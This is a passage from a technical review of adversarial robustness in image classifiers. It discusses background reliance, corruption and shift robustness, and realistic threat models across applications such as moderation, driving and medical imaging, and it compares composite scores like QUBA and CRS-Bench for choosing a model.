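The researchers also used Waterbirds, where 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land or water birds on water. They kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer. Accuracy then dropped more on pictures with the opposite background in all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks than in the standard networks.

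The case is therefore strong for L2 training but weak for the more common L-infinity training. Some larger L-infinity networks even relied on backgrounds less than their standard versions did, which the researchers say their theory does not explain. On the same ImageNet-9 measure, the gap between matching and random backgrounds grew from about six points to seven across the 11 pairs of Hesse and colleagues, which was not a significant change.

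Moayeri and colleagues also found that the ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for adversarially trained networks, while the ratio for ImageNet-C stayed roughly constant. They attribute the lower ObjectNet ratio to that dataset's unfamiliar backgrounds. But this ratio also tends to be lower for less accurate standard networks. On the trend line in the earlier example, it falls from 0.80 to 0.73 as clean accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. Effective robustness would be a fairer test, and the results with swapped backgrounds are more direct evidence of the backgrounds' effect.

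A misleading cue can raise robust accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers tinted most images from five CIFAR-10 classes red and most from the other five green. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate on test images with the same link, and this advantage was up to four times as large under attack. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, so an attacker limited to that budget could not remove it. High robust accuracy may therefore depend partly on a cue that will disappear when the data change.

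### Noise and blur against fog and contrast

The frequency account explains why adversarial training might help with some corruptions and hurt with others, a difference that an average over all corruptions can hide. Noise and blur mainly affect fine detail, which changes from one pixel to the next and so has a high spatial frequency, while fog and reduced contrast alter broad areas of light and shade, which have a low spatial frequency.

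A network can withstand noise by combining many pixels. If independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects 16 neighbouring pixels, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.025. Averaging does not reduce the effect of fog that brightens all 16 pixels by 0.1, because their average also rises by 0.1.

Adversarial training could make fog more harmful. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can darken one side of an edge and brighten the other, which erases any difference in brightness of up to 16/255, or about 0.06. A robust network has to ignore edges this faint, because an attacker could have added or removed them. If fog reduces a difference from 0.10 to 0.05, the edge becomes faint enough for the robust network to ignore, though a standard network may still use it.

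This account would help explain why the results on corruptions vary. It also fits the finding by Grabinski and others that a robust network's confidence was a worse guide to its errors under fog and brightness changes. The averages reported by Croce and colleagues and by Hesse and colleagues can't be used to test it, because they combine all the corruptions. Moayeri and colleagues used only the noise, blur and digital groups of ImageNet-C, so they didn't test whether their constant ratio holds under fog. An evaluator should report each corruption separately, especially for a camera that will be used outdoors.

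### Whether robust accuracy survives a shift

An attacker can also alter an image that already differs from the training data. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust networks on such attacks under 23 shifts in the images. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18% for CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity attacks, 31% for CIFAR-10 under L2 and 24% for ImageNet under L-infinity. A score from a standard test set therefore overstates the robustness of a system that will receive other kinds of images.

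The ranking of networks changes less. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also had higher robust accuracy on its shifted versions. Li and colleagues call that study's scope a "narrow setting" because it covered three shifts and 39 networks with ResNet or WideResNet designs. They tested far more networks and shifts, and still found a strong linear relation between the two accuracies for many of the shifts. An evaluator can therefore use the standard benchmark to shortlist candidates, but has to attack images from the intended setting to find out how robust the chosen network will be there.

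A classifier in use will receive some images that belong to none of its classes. It should give these low confidence, so that the system can reject them. Croce and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 networks pictures of house numbers, textures and the classes of CIFAR-100, and tested whether low confidence identified them. Networks trained for L-infinity robustness were generally worse at this than standard networks, while those trained for L2 robustness were about as good.

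## Deciding how much robustness matters in an application

In matched pairs of ImageNet networks, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. The robust network therefore makes more errors on ordinary images but fewer on attacked ones. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on where the classifier will be used and who might want it to fail.

### Six questions about the application

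1. Who gains if the classifier is wrong? A spammer gains when a filter passes a banned picture. Nobody gains when a sorting machine mistakes a ripe tomato for an unripe one. If nobody gains, robust accuracy deserves little weight.
2. What access does that person have? Someone who uploads files can set every pixel, while someone who walks past a camera can only change what the camera sees. It also matters whether they can obtain the weights, and how many attempts they can make before anyone notices.
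3. Is there an easier way to get the same result? A person who can edit a patient's record has no need to alter the scan.
4. What does an error cost? Attackers choose their errors, so the average cost of a mistake is a poor guide. An ordinary borrower who gets a loan by mistake can usually be made to repay it, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad.
5. Does anything check the output? A human reviewer or a second sensor may catch the error before it does harm.
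6. How often do ordinary conditions cause the same error? If fog hides more road signs than vandals do, accuracy in fog deserves more weight than accuracy under attack.

Surveys and case studies give some idea of the usual answers on access and on easier attacks.

### How much access outsiders have

Most robustness benchmarks assume that the attacker knows the network's weights. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in their systems. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share was 34.6% for access to the inputs, with or without access to the model.

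They also compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published black-box attacks need.

| Queries open to outsiders | Share of participants | Attack papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | |
| No answer | 19.1% | |

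An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows 100,000 or has no limit. In Grosse and colleagues' study, 24.1% of the participants had a system open to such an attack, or about 30% of those who answered the question. Grosse and colleagues see a mismatch between attacks and company limits because most attacks need 100 to 1,000 queries and few companies set their limit in that range, but this comparison leaves out systems with higher limits or none.

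The survey covered every kind of AI, so the shares for image classifiers may differ. It also recorded only the access that companies intend to give, but weights can leak. Even without a leak, keeping the weights secret gives little protection to a classifier built on a publicly available model, and 48.1% of participants had further trained someone else's model.

### What attackers have been seen to do

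In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports at the time. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

Apruzzese and colleagues then turned to a commercial phishing detector that uses several image classifiers to examine web pages. In July 2022 it passed 9,174 doubtful pages to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were crude, with a blurred logo on 23 of the 100 pages, cropping on 20, and no logo on 13. The researchers think it unlikely that anyone computed a gradient to make these pages, but say they can't be certain.

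The way the study selected pages may make crude tricks look more dominant than they are. When an attack fully succeeds, the detector is confident that the page is genuine, and the analysts never saw such pages. They also sorted screenshots by eye, and a person could not notice a change of 8/255 per pixel. The study is good evidence that crude tricks are common and work, but weak evidence that refined ones are rare.

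A second case, from Facebook, helps explain why a textbook attack on a deployed classifier is difficult. The company's defence against spam has four layers. The first looks for automated behaviour, which stops anyone from sending many test images in quick succession. The second checks whether the account is genuine, and the third checks whether its activity is normal. The last is a classifier that examines the image. A blocked user doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response the next time. The classifier's robust accuracy therefore describes only the last of the four layers.

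Research has paid little attention to real systems. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks and defences that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, only 20% included experiments on a real system, and 27% did not mention costs.

The number of queries is also a poor measure of how much effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors by rewriting web pages, the winning team needed 320 queries, but two people worked on the attack until the last of the contest's 42 days. The third-place team was one person who finished in 12 days with 608 queries. An evaluator who relies on a query limit should therefore ask how much skilled labour an attacker could put in.

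### The case against robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not build robust models at present. A robust model costs more to train and makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so it is worth building only if attacks are frequent or expensive enough to outweigh both drawbacks.

Raff and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker would have white-box access at most companies. An attacker who does has usually broken into the company already, and can then do damage in simpler ways. They cite a study in which attacks with only partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

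They also regard other safeguards as cheaper. A company can require a credit card or a security key to use the classifier. It can retrain the model regularly, so that an attack prepared on the old version may fail. It can also have people check a random sample of predictions. The checkers don't need to recognise an attack, because a successful one appears as a wrong label. If they find 20 wrong labels among 1,000, attacks and ordinary mistakes together probably affect less than 3% of all predictions.

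To test the argument, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight publicised cases, most from a collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. In one, an antivirus program ran on customers' computers, where anyone could take it apart. The researchers concede that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies in that case. The same reasoning applies to an image classifier that ships inside a phone app.

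Some of their cost figures look too high for image classifiers today. They estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the normal computation, whereas ten-step adversarial training takes about eleven times as much per weight update. A company can also start from a robust network whose weights RobustBench shares. But their cost model assumes that a robust network withstands every attack, which is far too generous, since the top ImageNet model on RobustBench still misclassifies about 40% of attacked images.

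Raff and colleagues accept the main objection to their argument, which is that attackers adapt. As a company closes the easier routes, an adversarial attack eventually becomes the easiest one left. They therefore want every company to plan for robustness in the long term. Governments, banks and firms whose models go into other companies' products should treat it as a priority now, because their attackers have more resources or more to gain. For these organisations, a rare attack can do more damage than a year of ordinary errors, so a low attack rate in the past offers little reassurance.

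Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after studying deployed systems with millions of users. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and they had full access to the systems. They found simple attacks more likely than small pixel changes but "just as hard to defend against", so defending against them is harder than the list of simple safeguards suggests. Many of the weaknesses came from the code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have removed them.

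They did find one advantage for defenders, which is that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component. A system can therefore stop responding after several suspicious inputs. Retraining on each new attack is less reliable, because attackers then look for another.

This evidence is a strong reason not to use robust accuracy under a norm budget as the main measure of security, but it is not a reason to avoid testing with an attacker in mind. Such tests should start with the crude changes that real attackers use, few of which fit within a budget of 8/255.

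### Content moderation and face recognition

People who post banned pictures have a clear reason to deceive a moderation system. They control every pixel of the file and can see whether the post stays up. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial image-moderation services and found that all three could be evaded with little effort, without gradients or knowledge of the model. They advise platforms to use such services as one layer among several.

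Resistance to deliberate changes deserves a large weight in moderation because some users edit banned pictures to get them past the classifier. An L-infinity score covers only part of this resistance, since users can also make visible edits as long as viewers can still make out the content. The evaluator should measure how often banned pictures get through after edits that ordinary users can make, and report this rate separately for each category of content. Clean accuracy still matters a great deal, because most pictures come from people who aren't trying to evade the classifier, and every false alarm removes a legitimate post.

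Face recognition can attract attackers with much more to gain. Raff and colleagues recount a fraud, reported by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, in which criminals obtained $77 million through a Chinese government system that checked faces before paying invoices. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or videos of a person.

A more robust classifier would probably not have prevented this. The faces shown to the system were those of the people whose identities the criminals had stolen, so "match" was the correct label. Raff and colleagues suggest registration in person and a cryptographic key instead. The case shows that a system can be insecure even if its classifier makes no mistakes.

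Robustness matters more when the attacker wears something that changes the classifier's label, such as the printed eyeglass frames in earlier research. Supervision then makes a large difference because, as Raff and colleagues point out, a conspicuous pattern on a hat may draw a guard's attention to the person who hoped to avoid it. A remote check through a phone has no guard, so an evaluator should give physical attacks more weight there. It also helps to count impersonation and evasion separately, because banks worry about impersonation and police forces about evasion.

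### Driving

Few people would profit from making a car misread a sign, but the error could kill someone. An attacker on the street can't directly change the pixels in the car's camera. Evtimov and colleagues rank methods of attack by difficulty. Replacing an image file is easy if the attacker can reach it, while stickers and projections take knowledge or equipment, and objects that fool depth sensors are harder to make and easier to notice. They cite an experiment in which projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings caused a vehicle to stop or leave its lane.

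A moving car also gets many views of the same object. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical attacks worked in some video frames but not in others, and they suggest treating such inconsistency as a sign of an attack. Suppose an altered sign fools the classifier in 30% of frames, independently of one another. A majority vote over 15 frames would then be wrong only 5% of the time, but it would be wrong 95% of the time if the sign fooled the classifier in 70% of frames. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real frames are not independent and the protection would be weaker than in this example.

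An attacker could also remove or cover the sign, which is easier. A car that compares the camera's output with a map has some protection against both attacks. The evaluator should therefore test the whole driving system as well as the classifier.

A car is far more likely to meet bad weather than a sign altered to fool a classifier. The side effects of adversarial training therefore matter, because the training lowered accuracy on corrupted images in the matched ImageNet pairs and may do particular harm in fog. A car maker who chose a network for its L-infinity score could end up with a less safe car. Separate results for fog, snow, rain and darkness deserve the most weight, followed by tests with altered objects in front of a real camera. The tests with altered objects should be included even though attacks are rare, because a failure can be fatal.

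### Medical imaging

A hospital classifier is more likely to fail because of a new scanner or a different group of patients than because of an attack. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of changing hospitals on chest X-ray classifiers. They trained two networks to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around it) on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital system.

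They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the chance that an X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. They also applied temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on CheXpert, and recorded the average confidence of wrong predictions on MIMIC-CXR.

| Network and condition | AUC, CheXpert | AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Confidence when wrong, before scaling | After scaling |
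|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.864 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.819 |
| ResNet-50, pleural effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, pleural effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.702 | 0.741 |

The AUC fell by 7 to 13 points without any attack. On pneumothorax, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 swapped rank between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a test at one hospital can mislead a buyer. The change in rank is less certain than the fall in AUC, because the CheXpert test had only 202 images and the 95% interval for DenseNet-121, from 0.872 to 0.989, lies entirely within that for ResNet-50.

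Zhang and colleagues looked for a cause with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a score. In 15 of DenseNet-121's 18 confident and correct findings of pneumothorax, the highlighted area was the upper right lung. All eight of its confident false alarms showed the same pattern. The network may have learned where pneumothorax tends to occur in the Stanford images instead of what it looks like. The researchers call this evidence suggestive.

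Confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four rows because each fitted temperature was below 1. The networks looked underconfident on the CheXpert images, but correcting for this did not consistently reduce calibration error on MIMIC-CXR. A hospital should fit the temperature on its own labelled images.

Image quality can matter as much as a change of hospital. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* tested two networks on small images of colon tissue in nine classes, degraded in ways that a microscope or camera might cause. A ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.68%, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% on out-of-focus images and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more robust to poor focus, at 72.32%, but hardly more robust to motion blur, at 40.74%.

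According to the paper, such probabilities are more useful in medicine than worst-case scores, but a hospital also needs to know how strong the blur will be and how often it will occur. If the 40.20% follows the PRBench protocol and leaves out images that the network mislabels when clean, about 36% of all blurred images get the right label. Overall accuracy would then fall by about one percentage point if 2% of images had such blur, and by about eleven if 20% did.

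Fraud is the main reason to consider attackers in medicine. Raff and colleagues doubt that anyone would alter a scan to change a diagnosis, because changing the medical record is easier, and they note that criminals who attack hospitals mostly use ransomware. These arguments hold for an outsider who wants to harm a patient or extort money, but they are weaker for a clinic that sends scans to an insurer whose classifier decides on payment. The clinic would gain from an error, and it controls the image file but can't edit the insurer's records. Submitting another patient's scan might still be simpler, so the insurer needs to check where images come from as well as use a robust classifier.

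For a classifier that assists doctors within a hospital, local results on accuracy, calibration and performance on damaged images should count most. An insurer has reason to give substantial weight to robust accuracy as well.

### Industrial and scientific sorting

A machine that grades fruit on a conveyor belt, or a program that sorts telescope images, usually gets its images from its owner's camera, so outsiders cannot submit any. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 25.1% of participants reported that outsiders had no access to the data, the inputs, the model or the outputs. Raff and colleagues likewise consider models for internal use less likely targets.

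An adversarially trained classifier would be a poor choice for most industrial sorting, because it loses clean accuracy to protect against an attack that nobody has a motive to make. On a line that handles 100,000 items a day, a loss of eight percentage points means 8,000 more wrongly sorted items every day. Dust on the lens and ageing lamps are more realistic threats, so the evaluator should test for those and check accuracy on rare classes, such as dangerous defects.

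The answer changes if someone outside the organisation gains from an error and controls what passes in front of the camera, as a farmer paid by grade does. Even then, hiding bad fruit under good fruit is easier than designing a pattern to fool the classifier, and occasional hand inspection would catch both.

### Whether robustness has value without an attacker

Some researchers think robustness is useful even when nobody is attacking the classifier, because it might make the classifier's decisions more like people's. A classifier with human-like categories would make errors that users could anticipate, and might work better on unfamiliar images.

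There is evidence that adversarially trained networks partly resemble human vision. Reznik and colleagues list studies in which images designed to change these networks' responses also changed people's judgements, and others that found effects in the visual cortex of monkeys. They also describe a 2020 experiment in which people were shown pictures that a standard and a robust network disagreed on, and tended to agree with the robust one. The shift from relying on texture to relying on shape in the networks of Hesse and others also suggests a resemblance.

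Reznik and colleagues' experiment shows that robustness does not guarantee human-like categories. They tested each of their four robust networks on pictures designed to make two of the other three disagree, which is a fairer test than using pictures aimed at the network itself. The networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, which is better than chance but clearly less accurate than predicting a person's choice from other people's answers. The ResNet-101, the least robust of the four under AutoAttack, agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L, the most robust. A more robust network therefore doesn't necessarily agree with people more, but these two networks also differ in design and training, so the result doesn't show that robustness reduces agreement.

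All the networks in the experiment were robust, so it can't show whether adversarial training makes a network resemble people more than standard training does. The earlier studies suggest that it sometimes does. Even so, an evaluator doesn't need to count that resemblance as an additional benefit of high robust accuracy. If resemblance matters for the sake of better results on unfamiliar images, the evaluator can measure those results directly, and they did not improve in the matched ImageNet pairs. If the application needs errors that people can anticipate, the evaluator should compare the classifier's answers with people's.

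### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate, and it requires providers to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

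Cybersecurity rules apply to vehicles and medical devices. UN Regulation No. 155 requires car makers to run a cybersecurity management system and to assess and manage the risks to each vehicle type. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires risk management for software, including information security. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses after sale.

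None of these provisions sets a minimum robust accuracy, a perturbation budget or a weight for robustness relative to clean accuracy. The common budgets of 8/255 and 4/255 have no legal force. A manufacturer therefore has to choose its own threshold and justify it based on the risks of the particular use.

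## Combining the properties to choose a model

Usually no candidate model is best on every test. In the matched ImageNet pairs, for example, adversarial training improved robustness but lowered accuracy and class balance. Ranking the candidates by a single score still requires deciding how much of one property makes up for a lack of another.

### The QUBA score step by step

QUBA, the combined score that Hesse and colleagues gave each of their 326 networks, stands for Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy. They calculate it from the nine properties in four steps:

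1. Find the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each property across the networks, leaving out the top and bottom 10%.
2. Subtract the mean from the network's own value $s_i$ and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the number of standard deviations by which the network differs from the average one.
3. Reverse the sign for calibration error and for the number of parameters (the network's size), because lower values are better for both.
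4. Multiply each result by a weight $w_i$, add them up and divide by the sum of the weights.

$$\mathrm{QUBA}=\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The next table shows these steps applied to EVA02-B/14, the network with the highest score, and to the average of the 11 adversarially trained networks in the matched pairs. The columns headed "Steps" give the result of the first three steps.

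| Property | Weight | Mean (standard deviation) | EVA02-B/14 | Steps | Adversarially trained | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1 | 0.80 (0.03) | 0.88 | 2.67 | 0.74 | −2.00 |
| Adversarial robustness | 1/3 | 0.19 (0.11) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 3.00 |
| Corruption robustness | 1/3 | 0.53 (0.23) | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Robustness to changed domains | 1/3 | 0.57 (0.15) | 0.86 | 1.93 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
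| Calibration error | 1 | 0.0045 (0.0027) | 0.0039 | 0.22 | 0.0068 | −0.85 |
| Class balance | 1 | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.83 | 2.50 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Object focus | 1/2 | 0.93 (0.02) | 0.97 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Shape bias | 1/2 | 0.31 (0.08) | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 5.13 |
| Parameters, in millions | 1 | 55 (43) | 87 | −0.74 | 86 | −0.72 |
| Weighted average | | | | 1.16 | | 0.04 |

The published score for EVA02-B/14 is 1.08 rather than 1.16, because the published means and standard deviations are rounded.

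Hesse and colleagues give each of the three kinds of robustness a third of the usual weight so that together they don't dominate the score. The weights add up to 6, so adversarial robustness counts for 1/18 of the total, or 5.6%. Hesse and colleagues also tried doubling the weight of one group of properties at a time. When they double the robustness group, the weights add up to 7 and adversarial robustness's share rises to 2/21, or 9.5%.

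Adversarially trained networks score 0.04 on average, and the standard networks paired with them average 0.12 by the same calculation. The gap is this small only because adversarial training greatly increases shape bias, the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture. If the score left out shape bias, the averages would be −0.42 and 0.15. Hesse and colleagues note that more shape bias isn't always better, since some applications depend on texture.

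### How other strengths make up for weak robustness

None of the five networks with the highest scores had adversarial training.

| Network | QUBA | Clean accuracy | Relative robustness, FGSM and PGD | Class balance | Parameters, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 87 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 69 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 88 |
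| Hiera-B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 51 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 43 |

Their relative robustness is between 0.21 and 0.28, about half the average of 0.52 for adversarially trained networks. This low robustness hardly affects their scores. If EVA02-B/14 had no robustness, its score would fall by only 0.11, to 0.97, and it would still rank second.

Any weighted average determines how much gain in one property offsets a loss in another. An increase in a property adds to the score in proportion to the property's weight divided by its standard deviation, which is 1/0.03, or 33, for clean accuracy and (1/3)/0.11, or 3, for adversarial robustness. One percentage point of clean accuracy therefore counts as much as 0.11 of relative robustness. In the matched pairs, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Offsetting that loss would take a gain of 0.88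 in relative robustness, but the actual gain was 0.40.

Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's relative robustness from 0.03 to 0.36 but lowered its clean accuracy from 76% to 64%. Its QUBA score fell from −0.31 to −0.75.

### How the attack changes the ranking

When Hesse and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack instead of FGSM and PGD, adversarially trained networks took all five top places. The weights were the same, but the mean and standard deviation used to scale robustness had changed. Most of the networks have almost no robustness under AutoAttack, so the mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation only 0.03. A ConvNeXt-B with a relative robustness of 0.72 is almost 23 standard deviations above the mean, which contributes about 1.3 to its published score of 1.45. One point of clean accuracy now adds only as much to the score as 0.03 of relative robustness.

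Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark. The scaling method seems to be at least as much of a problem. A standard deviation is a poor unit when nearly every network is close to zero and a few are far above it, especially if the calculation leaves out the top 10%, where most of the robust networks probably are. The unit is small because ordinary networks are all about equally weak, which has no bearing on how much a robust one is worth.

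Hesse and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depends on which networks supply the means and standard deviations. They drew 100 networks at random, recalculated the score for all 326, and repeated this five times. The average rank correlation was 0.97, so the choice of reference networks matters much less than the choice of attack.

### Mean ranks, thresholds and undominated networks

A simpler way to combine properties is to rank the networks on each one and average the ranks. Hesse and colleagues reject this for two reasons. Ranks ignore the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.1 points can count as much as a lead of 50. Adding a network can also change the order of the existing ones. Suppose network A has 80% clean and 50% robust accuracy, and network B has 74% and 56%. Each is first once and second once, so they tie. If a third network with 77% and 40% is added, A is still first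 and second, but B drops to third on clean accuracy. A now ranks ahead of B, although neither network's accuracy has changed.

The evaluator sets a minimum for each essential property so that a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Networks that fall below any minimum are rejected, and the rest are ranked. The table shows the five leading networks from the AutoAttack ranking, with each kind of robustness relative to clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-B appears twice because two groups trained it.

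| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Corruptions | Changed domains | QUBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B (a) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 1.45 |
| ConvNeXt-B (b) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.45 |
| ViT-B | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| Swin-B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| ViT-S | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 1.27 |

Thresholds of 0.75 for clean accuracy and 0.70 for accuracy under AutoAttack would exclude only ViT-S. The evaluator would choose ViT-B for a camera that takes blurred pictures and ConvNeXt-B (b) for a service that receives drawings.

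A robustness threshold can select the wrong model if the attacks used in the test are too weak. With a minimum relative robustness of 0.5 under FGSM and PGD, a ResNet-50 trained with the A1 recipe would pass at 0.55, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 would fail at 0.36. Yet networks trained with A1 keep on average only 5% of their correct answers under AutoAttack. A 50% threshold also fails a model at 49.9% and passes one at 50.1%, although the margin of error on 5,000 images is about 1.4 points. Candidates this close to the threshold are worth retesting on more images.

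An evaluator can also narrow the choice without weights or thresholds. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. The evaluator removes every dominated network and keeps the rest, which economists call the Pareto set. On the four properties in the table, Swin-B dominates ViT-S and ConvNeXt-B (a), so Swin-B, ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B (b) remain.

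ConvNeXt-B (a) nevertheless has a higher QUBA score than Swin-B, partly because it leads by 0.95 to 0.94 on object focus, which measures how little a network relies on backgrounds. Object focus varies so little between networks that this difference of 0.01 affects the QUBA score about as much as a difference of 0.11 on changed domains. Someone who doesn't care about such a small difference is better off leaving object focus out of the comparison.

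The Pareto set is less useful with many properties. If nine properties were unrelated, a network would beat another on all of them only once in 512 comparisons. In practice, most of the properties tend to improve together, so dominance is more common. Even so, none of the top five networks in the original QUBA ranking dominates another. An evaluator should therefore choose the few properties that matter before looking for dominated candidates.

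### CRS-Bench for medical images

*CRS-Bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combines averages, dominance and a penalty for the weakest property into one score. It compares 15 encoders on skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. An encoder is a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, on which a small classifier can be trained.

They measured four properties. Discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), averaged over the classes. Calibration is based on expected calibration error. Label efficiency is the share of an encoder's AUC that remains when the classifier trains on only 1% to 25% of the labels. Robustness depends on how far the AUC falls under blur, JPEG compression, lower contrast, noise and cropping. For X-rays, it also depends on how far the AUC falls at a different hospital system. None of these tests is an adversarial attack, so the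 robustness score doesn't measure how well an encoder resists one.

They rescale each property to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the Clinical Reliability Score:

$$\mathrm{CRS}=0.60\,D+0.25\,S+0.15\,W$$

$D$ is the share of the other encoders that this one dominates, and $W$ is its lowest result on any property. $S$ measures closeness to a perfect profile. It is 1 minus the average squared shortfall from 1, so one large shortfall lowers $S$ more than several small ones with the same total.

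For example, one encoder has results of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on the four properties, and another has 0.7 on all four. Both average 0.7, but the uneven encoder has an $S$ of 0.79 and a $W$ of 0.1, while the even one has an $S$ of 0.91 and a $W$ of 0.7. Together, these two terms add 0.21 to the uneven encoder's score and 0.33 to the even one's. The uneven encoder will probably also have a low $D$, because it can dominate only encoders whose result on the fourth property is 0.1 or lower.

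Ranking by this score instead of by AUC reversed the order of 21 of the 105 pairs of encoders. PanDerm, an encoder trained on skin images, rose from fourth place to first, mainly because of its robustness. Its score of 0.703 is practically equal to MedSigLIP's 0.701. When Lin and colleagues resampled their results 10,000 times, the same three encoders always took the top three places, but none was clearly the best.

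An evaluator who expects attackers could add robust accuracy as a fifth property. $W$ would then be close to zero for every standard encoder, and dominance would be harder to achieve. But with a weight of only 0.15 on $W$, the other terms could still make up for a complete lack of robustness, so a threshold is safer where robustness is essential.

### Expected cost

None of these scores uses the cost of an error. If the evaluator can estimate it, the comparison becomes much simpler. Let $q$ be the share of images that are attacked, $a$ the clean accuracy and $r$ the robust accuracy. An ordinary error costs 1 and an error on an attacked image costs $K$. The expected cost per image is

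$$C=(1-q)(1-a)+qK(1-r)$$

If the robust network loses $\Delta a$ in clean accuracy and gains $\Delta r$ under attack, it is cheaper when the share of attacked images exceeds

$$q^*=\frac{\Delta a}{\Delta a+K\,\Delta r}$$

In Bunzel's ImageNet averages, for example, robust networks have a clean accuracy 8.52 points below that of standard networks of the same design, and a robust accuracy of 46.69%. If a standard network gets every attacked image wrong, $q^*$ is 0.0852/(0.0852 + 0.4669), or about 15%. If an error on an attacked image is also ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, $q^*$ falls to about 1.8%.

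Assuming that standard networks have zero robust accuracy is nearly correct for a white-box attack. The standard networks in the 11 pairs of Hesse and colleagues kept 4% of their correct answers under AutoAttack, so they still classified about 3% of all images correctly. Using 3% instead of zero raises the break-even share only from 15% to 16%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other comparisons. The figures from Hesse and colleagues already include the small robustness of the standard networks.

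| Comparison | Clean accuracy lost | Gain under attack | Break-even, equal cost | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunzel, same design | 8.5 points | 46.7 points | 15% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Hesse and colleagues, 11 pairs | 8 points | 47 points | 15% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| Bunzel, best standard network | 17.9 points | 46.7 points | 28% | 3.7% | 0.38% |

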